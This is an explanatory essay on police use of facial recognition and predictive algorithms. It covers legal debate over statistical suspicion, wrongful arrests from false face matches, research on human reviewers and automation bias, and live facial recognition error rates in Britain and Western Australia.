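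This matters for AI because detectives can follow only so many people, which keeps most of us safe from their mistakes. Software that checks every face or every camera removes that protection, even if it is more accurate than they are. Bambauer would still allow it. If a program could spot street drug sales on video and was usually right, she would have police respond to a random selection of its alerts. Chance would then decide which of several equally suspicious people the police stop, which she thinks is fairer than letting officers decide. She also hopes it would shift some searches that find nothing from poor neighbourhoods to rich ones.

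Random selection is a serious answer to discrimination, and the New York figures are a reason to want it, though I suspect many people would find it odd to learn that police had searched them because of a lottery. The harder problem is that someone has to set an acceptable hassle rate, and Bambauer expects courts to resist precise numbers.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, is also open to statistical evidence but attaches more conditions. He asks whether a tool meets principles of fit, validity and fairness. *Fit* means that the prediction has to address the legal question being decided. A model might correctly estimate that Daniel Marsh, the suspect in the drill theft, has a 40% chance of being arrested for something in the next two years, but that is almost no help to a magistrate deciding whether two stolen drills are in his flat today. *Validity* means that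 the tool has to predict what it is supposed to predict, and *fairness* limits which traits it may use and how.

In later work, Slobogin argues that police shouldn't act on a risk score, even a very accurate one, unless they have directly observed risky conduct. This condition would rule out much of what police might want from such a model, because a prediction could strengthen the grounds for a stop but couldn't justify one by itself.

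### The drug dog

American courts already accept alerts from tested drug dogs, even though the dogs can't explain them. Blackman (2014), in *Predictive Policing and Probable Cause*, asked whether algorithms could work like "virtual drug dogs", whose alerts would justify a further search. Goldberg, in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry*, groups drug dogs with facial recognition and DNA matching because all three replace an officer's observations with a test result.

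The leading case is *Florida v. Harris* (2013; opinion on FindLaw). A sheriff's officer, William Wheetley, pulled over Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking, had an open beer and refused a search. Wheetley walked his drug-detection dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to smell, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

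Florida's supreme court threw out the evidence because it wanted records of how often Aldo, the drug-detection dog, had alerted in the field when there were no drugs. His handler, Officer Wheetley, had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kagan wrote that field records can mislead, because a dog may smell drugs that are no longer there or that the officer failed to find. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are. If a dog has performed well in such tests and the defendant doesn't dispute it, a court should find probable cause. The defendant may challenge the tests or argue that the particular alert was unreliable, for instance because the handler prompted the dog.

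Supporters of statistical suspicion can take a lot from this ruling, because the Court accepted Aldo's performance in tests as a reason to trust him without asking how his nose works. A face search is fairly similar, since researchers can test it on photographs of people whose identities they know. A model that predicts who will commit a crime is much less similar, because researchers can't set up a test with people they already know will offend. They have to check the model against police records, which are the sort of field data that the Court distrusted.

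How often a tool's alerts are right also depends on how common the thing being looked for is, which controlled tests don't measure. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars that contain drugs and to 5% of cars that don't. If police walk it past 10,000 cars and only 100 contain drugs, it will alert correctly to 95 cars and wrongly to 495, so an alert means about a 16% chance of drugs. If 3,000 of the cars contain drugs, the same dog's alerts will be right about 89% of the time. A nervous driver whom police have already pulled over may be like a car in the second group, but a stranger whose photo happens to be in a huge database is more like a car in the first. A judge who hears only that a tool is "95% accurate" therefore can't tell how likely it is to be right about a particular suspect.

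Courts refuse to set a number that every tool must reach. The Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages", because it depends on all the circumstances. Another, practical reason is that affidavits leave things out, such as other leads that came to nothing. A judge can roughly allow for these omissions, but a precise figure might make the listed facts look like the whole story.

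*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked state and federal trial judges to express legal standards as percentages. Their figures for probable cause varied widely, and on the whole they put it at nearly the same level as "more likely than not", although the law sets it lower. So whether a 40% chance justifies a search may depend on which judge is on duty. Because no court will state a figure, developers can't design a tool to meet the standard, and defence lawyers can't easily show that a tool falls short of it.

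### Missing facts and missing explanations

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), Michael Rich argues that a prediction can't amount to individualised suspicion on its own, because even an accurate model has access only to its inputs. He points out that these systems decide whether the known facts add up to suspicion, a step that only humans used to perform. Officers and judges are legally required to consider all the circumstances. If Marsh had his arm in a cast on the day of the theft, a detective who met him would want to rethink the case, but a model with no field for injuries would not change his score.

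This is right, but it is an argument against relying on a prediction alone. The officer can still add what the model lacks. The Supreme Court treats the drug-courier profiles that police use at airports in much the same way. A fact's weight does not change because it appears in a profile, and the judge decides afresh whether the facts justify suspicion. Unfortunately, letting officers add facts removes some of the benefit of prediction, since they can also explain away a low score. Under New York's scoring rule, an officer who wanted to make a stop could tick "suspicious object". Goel and his colleagues accepted that a model like theirs would need regular updates as officers changed their behaviour.

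Andrew Guthrie Ferguson objects that police may have too many facts. When the Supreme Court approved brief stops in *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer watching a stranger knew only what he could see. Now he might learn the stranger's name from a camera, then look up his car's movements, his debts and his friends. Something in those records will look suspicious. Suppose police can check 200 facts about a person, and each has a 1% chance of looking incriminating by coincidence. If the facts are independent, about 87% of innocent people will have at least one that looks incriminating, and about 60% will have two or more.

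Ferguson's earlier paper, *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), described the technology's early results as "strikingly successful" in reducing crime. His later objection is strongest against an officer who searches the data freely and picks out whatever looks bad. A tested model fixes in advance which facts count and how much, so it also counts the facts in a suspect's favour. Bambauer (2015) argues similarly in *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing* that filtering data can give police more of what is relevant while showing them less of everything else. That seems to me a good reply, provided that officers see only the model's result. If they can also open the full file, Ferguson's objection applies again.

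Kiel Brennan-Marquez raises a fundamental objection in *Plausible Cause* (2017). He argues that, until recently, requiring police to explain their suspicions was also how courts made sure police searched roughly the right people, because a bad explanation usually meant a bad guess. Powerful models change this because their predictions can be accurate without any explanation. We then have to ask whether explanations matter for some other reason.

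He thinks they do. A judge who hears why police suspect someone can ask not only how likely they are to be right, but also whether the reason is lawful, whether it would apply to half the city, and whether the suspect has an answer to it. Marsh can respond to "your car was outside the shop" by showing that he had lent it to his brother, but he has no way to respond to "the system gives you 0.71".

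A judge can rely on a drug dog's alert, even though Aldo explained nothing, because she knows that the dog alerts when it smells drugs. She can also see what might go wrong, such as an old smell or a handler's cue. She may have no such explanation to test when a prediction comes from a model built from thousands of interacting variables. The New York study suggests a partial solution, because the simple scoring rule did almost as well as the full model and any judge could understand it. When a simple rule works that well, courts have little reason to accept a prediction that nobody can explain. Otherwise, a court has to choose between accuracy and an argument it can follow. I think it should insist on the argument when deciding whether to allow a search of someone's home.

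*Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* also warns that the standard for a stop could gradually fall without any court choosing to lower it. Running a prediction usually isn't a "search" in the constitutional sense, so police don't need a warrant for it, and courts may treat the result as just another tip.

### When arrests feed the predictions

*Stuck in a Pattern* (Robinson and Koepke, 2016) divides predictive policing tools into those that map likely "hot spots" and those that score individuals. Both kinds can learn from police records, which describe what police did as well as what criminals did.

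Two neighbourhoods can have the same amount of drug dealing but different numbers of arrests. If police patrolled the first more last year, they might have made 60 arrests there and 40 in the second. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to past arrests would then have police spend 60% of their time in the first neighbourhood. They would make about 60% of their arrests there, and adding those arrests to the data would preserve the disparity. If the department instead sent every spare car to the neighbourhood with the most arrests, the gap would grow each year. In both cases the forecast would look accurate, because police make more arrests where they patrol more.

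Chappell's *NYU Study Shows ‘Predictive Policing Systems’ Promote Bad Data, Bad Policing* reports that researchers at New York University found this danger in at least 13 cities whose police had a history of misconduct. False or biased records then shape the predictions. The loop affects records of crimes reported by the public less than records of drug arrests, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not patrol cars are nearby.

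The risk of a feedback loop also depends on what the model predicts. The stop-and-frisk model used the share of stops that found a weapon, not the number of weapons found. Thousands of fruitless stops in one housing project would lower that share and make the model less likely to recommend stops there. Its scoring rule required more evidence in heavily policed minority neighbourhoods. A feedback loop therefore isn't inevitable, but a department that counts arrests is likely to create one.

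Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* is the best-known attempt to score individuals. It ranked people by their risk of being involved in violence, as offender or victim, using details such as age and criminal record. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated an early version from 2013 with 426 people on it. They were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on the list, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list was meant to prevent violence, but the researchers suggested that some officers had used it to look for suspects after shootings. The resulting arrests could make the predictions look right. Chicago dropped the list in 2019.

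Scoring individuals has met more resistance since then, but it hasn't disappeared. In Europe, a ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality took effect in February 2025. Two months later, the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was working on a tool to predict who might commit murder, which the ministry said was only for research. In the United States, Slobogin wrote in 2025 that police were relying more and more on algorithms to identify risky places and people. He also thought the combined constitutional problems could end the practice.

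Forecasting where crime will happen still has more respectable defenders than forecasting who will commit it. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* treats place-based forecasting, when departments use it openly and with discipline, as an extension of hot spots policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. But while a good forecast about a street corner is a reason to send a patrol there, it is a poor reason to search the people standing on it.

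### Where the four views part

People on all four sides could agree that Marsh shouldn't go to jail because of a bad match. Much of their disagreement is about what happens in practice, and evidence could settle at least some of it:

- Do human checks work? If they don't, adding a person to a tested system may make it less accurate, which would help the statistical view as well as the prohibitionists.
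- Does an AI-drafted report preserve the officer's account? Every view except an outright ban relies on somebody swearing to what they saw, and even a good model needs honest inputs.
- Do judges catch errors? Binding rules on disclosure assume that a judge will do something with the information. *Florida v. Harris* assumes that a defendant will get a real chance to challenge the test, which usually comes after the search.
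- Do police obey the rules? A requirement for corroboration protects nobody if detectives ignore it, and a model that may only veto stops is no better if officers learn which box to tick.

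## Do people catch a false face match before a warrant is sought?

Police sometimes catch a false face match before seeking a warrant. In 2025, police in two neighbouring North Dakota cities had the same face match to Angela Lipps, the Tennessee woman whose bank records later cleared her. Detectives in West Fargo decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in their city, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). But a detective in Fargo got a warrant, and Lipps went to jail. The two forces were investigating separate incidents, so their evidence may have differed.

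### From a still to a list of names

A retrospective face search starts with a *probe image*, the picture of the unknown person. In the drill theft, this is the still of the man in the grey jacket. The software finds the face in the image and converts its features into a numerical code called a *template*. It compares this template with those of the photographs in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. Then it returns the highest-scoring faces as a *candidate list*, which can include dozens or even hundreds of people. An analyst looks for the thief among them and sends a name to the detective, who may put that person's photograph in a line-up for a witness.

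The software can't tell whether the thief is in the database. If he isn't, it still returns a ranked list of the closest photographs, all of them of other people. A minimum similarity score can shorten the list, but a good lookalike will pass it. Even if the thief is in the database, everyone else on the list is innocent. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Robert Dillon's lawsuit over his arrest in Florida, adds that the thief's photograph may be far down the list.

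A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also a stranger who looks very much like him. McConvey reports that Florida's shared system holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, and that 221 agencies can use it. So a Florida driver who has never been in trouble with the police can come up as a possible match.

Officers often pass on the similarity score along with the name. Dillon's score was 93% and Jalil Richardson's was 85%, but neither man was the culprit. A score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance of guilt, and the scale differs between systems. A former security guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, swore that its system had sent him false alerts with scores of 100%, sometimes for people who looked nothing alike. He estimated that up to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director estimated about 10%, according to Biometric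 Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

The much better figures that vendors quote usually come from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a fairly hard one, in which testers searched a database of 1.6 million mugshots for people who were all in it. Leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten between 80% and 97% of the time, and software has improved since then. But a test like this measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, and a detective who has been given a name by the software doesn't know whether the thief is in the database at all.

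### What a line-up is worth

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thief is in the database, and that if he is, the software puts him on the candidate list 90% of the time. A search then returns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true candidates. If it also returns 10 false ones, a candidate picked at random would be the thief about 4% of the time (0.45 / 10.45).

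She puts the candidate's photo in a line-up, and the store manager picks him. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the manager is to pick the thief than to pick an innocent suspect. Suppose the manager is six times as likely to pick the thief. Before the line-up, the odds that the candidate was the thief were 0.45 to 10. The identification raises them sixfold to 2.7 to 10, a probability of about 21%, so he is probably still the wrong man.

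A ratio of six might be reasonable if the suspect had come to the detective's attention through, for example, a tip. But software put this suspect in the line-up because he resembles the thief. If the resemblance is so close that the manager would be only 1.5 times as likely to pick the real thief as an innocent lookalike, the odds become 0.675 to 10, and the probability is about 6%. The manager's identification would then add almost no evidence, even if the manager is sincere and very confident.

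By comparison, suppose the parking camera that recorded the suspect's car had an even chance of recording the thief's car, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of recording an innocent candidate's car because he happened to be near the store. The recording would multiply the odds by 500, to 225 to 10, and raise the probability from 4% to about 96%. The camera helps so much because looking like the thief doesn't make a man's car more likely to be outside the store.

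Analysts don't pick at random, and the first face on a list is more likely to be the thief than the tenth. A skilled analyst with a clear image could give the detective a candidate with a far better than 4% chance of being the thief. But the analyst also chooses by appearance, so if the chosen candidate is innocent, he is probably the best lookalike on the list, which makes the line-up less useful. Nobody can give the correct figures for a particular search without knowing how often the culprits in such cases are in the database.

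### Testing the people who check

White and his colleagues tested how well people review candidate lists at the Australian Passport Office, which uses face searches to catch applicants who already have a passport in another name. Each participant saw a photo of an applicant and eight similar faces that software had picked from more than a million passport photos. On half the lists, one of the eight was an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose the match or say there wasn't one.

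Untrained students and members of the public were right on 47.6% of the lists, and passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work were right on 48.1%. Answering "no match" every time would have scored 50%. Years of experience made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

The office's specialist facial examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They missed about as many true matches as everyone else but picked the wrong face less often, the error that matters most to an innocent person on the list. The study included only seven examiners, though, and White and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had made them good or people who were already good had stayed in the job.

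Police have more than 18 seconds, and examiners do better with more time, but extra time may not help untrained reviewers much. In an earlier round, 36 students with no time limit were right on 45.1% of the lists for adult applicants. Police also have a harder task in one respect, because the experiment compared only passport photos, taken from the front in good light. However, some of the photos were taken ten years apart, which made the experiment harder than it would have been with recent photos. These results can't reliably predict the error rate of any police unit, but they are a good reason not to assume that people can match faces because it is their job.

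White and his colleagues also found that people confused the software's candidates more easily than the faces humans had chosen for earlier experiments. A search of millions of faces finds closer lookalikes, so better software can make the reviewer's job harder.

This may also affect some demographic groups more than others. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says tests have repeatedly found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, older people and the young. In the Australian study, however, reviewers were slightly more accurate on faces that weren't white (52.3%) than on white faces (48.1%). White and his colleagues suggest that the software had found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If so, reviewers could also make more mistakes with groups that are over-represented in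 a mugshot database, on top of any bias in the algorithm.

Comparing a photograph with a living person isn't much more reliable. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers checked ID photos against the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else.

None of the reviewers in these studies had been told that a computer had already made a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how such information affects people's judgments. The researchers showed paid volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled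 "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer.

When shown faces of two different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% with a "same person" label and 17% with a "different people" label. They could tell faces apart about equally well with or without a label, so they were still looking at the faces. The labels changed how similar two faces had to be before volunteers called them a match.

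This is clear evidence of bias, but the effect is moderate. Most of the errors volunteers made when the label was wrong also occurred when there was no label. A police force that hid the computer's verdict from its analysts would therefore still get errors, because most people are bad at matching strangers' faces. The volunteers also weren't police officers and had nothing to lose by making a mistake.

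A label from a human swayed the volunteers as much as one from a computer, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's. This is a problem for a procedure like the NYPD's, in which a colleague reviews the investigator's choice. If the colleague knows which candidate the investigator picked, the second opinion is not fully independent.

Later research suggests that people rely more on the software in poor conditions. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces. A blurred or shadowed still might have a similar effect, though they didn't test one. People also rely on the algorithm more when they are in a hurry, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation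 Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). That paper describes an earlier experiment in which a made-up algorithm was wrong on 20% of the trials. Participants tended to follow its labels even when told to ignore them. The line "investigative lead only" at the top of a match report is a similar instruction, so it may not have much effect.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that software can also help people notice mismatches when these are rare, as they are at a passport desk. In a police search, however, nearly every candidate is a mismatch. A 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, cited by Howard and colleagues, showed that accuracy can improve when an examiner and an algorithm judge the same faces separately and a third party combines the results. The examiners in that study could take months to decide, but a police force could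 apply the same principle more quickly by having its analyst record an opinion before seeing any scores, and by not telling the second reviewer what the first one thought.

A police department could also choose its analysts by testing them, which would cost far less than a lawsuit. Both Australian studies recommended testing because individuals differed so widely, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) then examined how a passport office should select the staff who review candidate lists.

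### Six arrests

The experiments measure only how well people compare faces. In real cases, police usually had several other chances to notice that they had the wrong person.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face match and a photo line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. The line-up was supposed to check the match, but it repeated the error. The same sequence led Detroit police to arrest Michael Oliver six months before Williams and Porcha Woodruff three years after him. The city later agreed to stop seeking warrants based on a match and a line-up alone.

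In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park and then found out that it was stolen. After facial recognition software produced Jalil Richardson's name, investigators showed a line-up to the buyer and his brother. If both men chose from a line-up built around the same lookalike, they could make the same mistake, so two identifications may not be stronger evidence than one. Time cards put Richardson at work, and that evidence didn't depend on his face. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Florida, Reason reported, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

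Robert Dillon's case is the best documented, although the details come from his own complaint and no court has ruled on them. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance video playing on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office then ran the face search on these photographs or on similarly poor images. The sergeant reported that Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant apparently didn't mention how many other candidates there were or how high they had scored.

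The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, then phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell also requested licence plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after it. The restaurant's manager had already told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer. Together, these facts should have made anyone doubt the match, even though a man can travel without his own car and a suspect will usually deny the crime.

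According to the complaint, the warrant application gave the judge the 93% figure and said that the manager had picked Dillon from a line-up, but it didn't say that the manager had been busy and had missed much of what happened. Her choice was also weak evidence because she made it more than two months after the incident. Nobody showed the line-up to the girl. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail and was prosecuted for months before the charges were dropped.

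On this account, O'Connell had the information he needed and more than enough time, since the investigation was idle for six months. He told Dillon on the phone that he was "convinced". It is hard to tell automation bias from ordinary stubbornness in a single case, but either way, a rule requiring him to look for more evidence wouldn't have been enough unless it also required him to disclose what he found. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's shared database, responded to the lawsuit by saying that its results are never "matches" and that police must investigate independently.

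The failure in the Lipps case was more basic, because Fargo's detectives misunderstood which picture the software had searched for. A woman had used fake identity documents to take money from local banks. West Fargo police searched for the photo on a fake ID with Clearview AI's software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media. Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance pictures. A fraudster can put anyone's photo on a fake ID, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person in that photo, who might have been another victim.

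A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photos, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). This was a human check, but it relied on the kind of visual comparison that people in the experiments often got wrong, and the detective already had a name. Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away, says in her lawsuit that she and the woman in the video had different features, builds and tattoos, and that no witness at the banks had identified her.

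Lipps was in custody for nearly six months. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in a Tennessee jail also concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter. Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust but not to Lipps herself, because the investigation was still open.

In court, Fargo and the detective, Lucas Heck, deny violating Lipps's rights, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They say that other agencies ran the searches and that investigators used the result alongside other methods. They deny that Heck presented Lipps as positively identified or failed to investigate further. They also claim qualified immunity, the doctrine that can shield officers from damages, and say that any fault lies with Lipps or with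 parties the city doesn't control. But the city concedes that it had no formal written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city wants the case dismissed with prejudice, which would stop Lipps from bringing the same claims again.

If those "other methods" amounted to looking at more photographs of Lipps, they weren't independent of the match. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* now says officers should submit all probe images from an incident, which would at least have put the woman in the bank video into the search.

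A later case in Jacksonville shows that police can arrest the wrong man even when the software identifies the face correctly. A sex offender took two pictures from a supermarket manager's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. Police ran the pictures through Florida's database and arrested the manager, McConvey reports. A facial examiner could not have prevented this by comparing the pictures more carefully, because they did show the manager. Police needed to find out who controlled the account that sent them.

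In Kimberlee Williams's case, details about the false face match were lost as it passed from one person to another. Someone impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties in late 2019 and early 2020. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told the other two counties even less, saying only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was a suspect in the first county's case.

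By then, nobody reading the message could have known it showed a computer match, let alone asked for the candidate list. The detectives compared photographs and thought the two women looked alike, according to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, which represents Williams. Williams was living in Oklahoma and says she had never been to Maryland. Location tags on her social media posts could have supported this. The fraudster had also used a cheque made out to somebody unconnected with the accounts, but the detectives didn't investigate that name. They applied for a warrant without telling the court about the face search, and Williams spent six months in jail.

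In Britain, Thames Valley Police's super-recognisers might have rejected the false match to Alvi Choudhury if the force had consulted them, and the research suggests that asking people with proven ability to recognise faces would have been worthwhile. Asking where Choudhury had been that day might also have exposed the error.

Distance should have been a warning in at least four of these six cases. The invented example treated all 10 false candidates alike, but a man who lives 300 miles from a restaurant is much less likely to be one of its regulars than a man who lives down the road. A search of a statewide or national database ranks faces without accounting for distance, so the detective has to take it into account.

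Police have also missed visible differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Some officials do notice a false match, but in one Reno case this happened only after the arrest. A casino's face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, and a police officer arrested him. A city prosecutor's office couldn't confirm that he was the banned man and asked a detective, Monique Sheahan, to look into it. She watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he wasn't Killinger. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

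### Fifteen known arrests, and an unknown number of searches

By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after relying on false face matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the innocent person from a line-up. Of the six people above, the count omits only Choudhury, who was arrested in Britain. It includes Killinger, although a casino rather than the police ran the search.

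The list is incomplete. It leaves out the supermarket manager's arrest, which came to light later and might not belong there anyway, since the software had found the right face. It also leaves out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit over a 2024 arrest in Kentucky is going ahead (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026), and a man named Perryman, who sued over an arrest in Minnesota. Perryman's complaint, published by the ACLU of Minnesota (2023), names the operators of a county facial recognition system among the defendants.

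Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and the public learned of it in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis, also in 2021, became public in January 2025. If other cases take as long, some wrongful arrests from 2024 and 2025 are probably still unknown.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests wouldn't show how often face searches lead to them, because nobody knows how many searches American police have run. Fifteen errors in 20,000 searches would be alarming, but fifteen in several million would strongly support the technology's defenders. The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per search, as a police chief might prefer, or per arrest, as a defence lawyer might. If a force runs 1,000 searches and arrests 20 people as a result, two of whom are innocent, its wrongful arrests amount to 0.2% of searches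 but 10% of arrests.

To calculate either rate, a force would have to log every search, including those that produced nothing. For each one, it would need to record the quality of the probe image, the number of candidates, whether an analyst put a name forward, what independent evidence the detective found, and whether there was an arrest. It would then have to follow each case to the end and, if prosecutors dropped it, find out why, since a dismissal may mean that the suspect was innocent or just that a witness moved away. It would also have to tell the people it arrested about the search, because they are the most likely to know if the match was wrong.

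These records would still miss false leads that detectives discard and innocent people who plead guilty. Controlled tests could fill part of the gap. White and his colleagues suggest planting known matches among the candidate lists that staff routinely review, to see how many they find. Police could also take solved cases, remove the culprit's photographs from a copy of the database, and run the searches again. Any name an analyst put forward would then be a false match, so the force could measure how often its staff pick someone when the culprit isn't in the database.

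## Can officers check a live alert before they stop someone?

An officer who gets a live alert can reject some false matches by comparing two pictures with the person walking towards her, but she usually has to stop the person to find out who they are. A detective with a face match can spend weeks looking for other evidence, while the officer on the street may have half a minute and doesn't have to ask a judge before stopping someone.

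If a court has issued a warrant for the arrest of Daniel Marsh, the suspect in the drill theft, a judge has already considered the case against him, but not whether the man outside the station is Marsh.

### From watchlist to identity check

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) says it makes a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each live deployment and deletes it afterwards. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* says the list has about 17,000 people, most of them photographed in custody. The Met doesn't use CCTV stills because they aren't accurate enough.

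As with a mugshot database, a longer watchlist produces more false matches. Evaluators of a system that Essex Police had tried found about one false match per 5,700 faces when the watchlist held 18,000 photographs, and one per 57,000 when it held 1,800, Biometric Update reported. The system correctly identified the same share of people on the watchlist in both tests.

Police also choose a *threshold*, the lowest similarity score that produces an alert. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also wrongly flags more people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.64, and South Wales Police use the same setting. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software, false matches increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025).

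When a face scores above the threshold, an *operator*, often in a police van, sees the camera image beside the watchlist photograph. If the match looks credible, nearby officers go to find the person. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* explains that officers consider how alike the images are, the score, and environmental and technical factors before deciding whether to speak to someone. It adds that an alert is not, by itself, grounds for an arrest. Officers check the person's identity last, by asking for a name, looking at documents or, in some cases, asking for fingerprints.

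In Croydon, south London, the Met has fixed cameras to street furniture, and operators watch the footage remotely. This frees the vans for use elsewhere, but remote operators can't see the person directly, as operators in a van can.

The officer also has to know why someone is on the list. The Straits Times reported two alerts within about an hour and a half at a deployment in Victoria, central London, in May 2026. Officers briefly questioned the first man and let him go because his alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. They handcuffed the second on the pavement and waited for a van.

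### How often the alerts are wrong

Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition from June to October 2026. The force reports wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned, but dividing the same errors by the number of alerts gives a much higher error rate. The early figures come from Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* and Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*.

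| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | over 130,000 | 33 | 2 | about 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

People deciding whether to walk past the camera can use the share of faces that trigger a false alert to judge how unlikely they are to be wrongly flagged. Officers need the share of alerts that are false, since they only deal with people the system has flagged. After three months, about one alert in 26 had pointed to the wrong person.

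Bill Rowlings, chief executive of Civil Liberties Australia, argues that nobody will know the error rate until the cases of all 122 people arrested have been heard, and that the rate will be 50% if half of them aren't convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). But that figure wouldn't measure misidentification, because police can identify someone correctly and still fail to prove the charge. Of the first 79 arrests, 36 involved outstanding warrants, so the main question on the street was whether officers had the right person.

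The Met has more experience with the technology. In the year to September 2025, its live deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The rate of false alerts per face was roughly half Western Australia's, even though the Australian watchlist had only about 4,000 people. The threshold, the lighting or how each force records errors might explain the difference.

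By May 2026, the Met had counted around 2,500 arrests using live facial recognition (LFR) since the start of 2024. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces in six months and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert. That is far fewer false alerts than at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,554 of South Wales Police's 2,632 alerts were wrong.

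National figures are much less complete. The British government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Arrest totals can also include people the cameras didn't find. Suffolk police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, two of them during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

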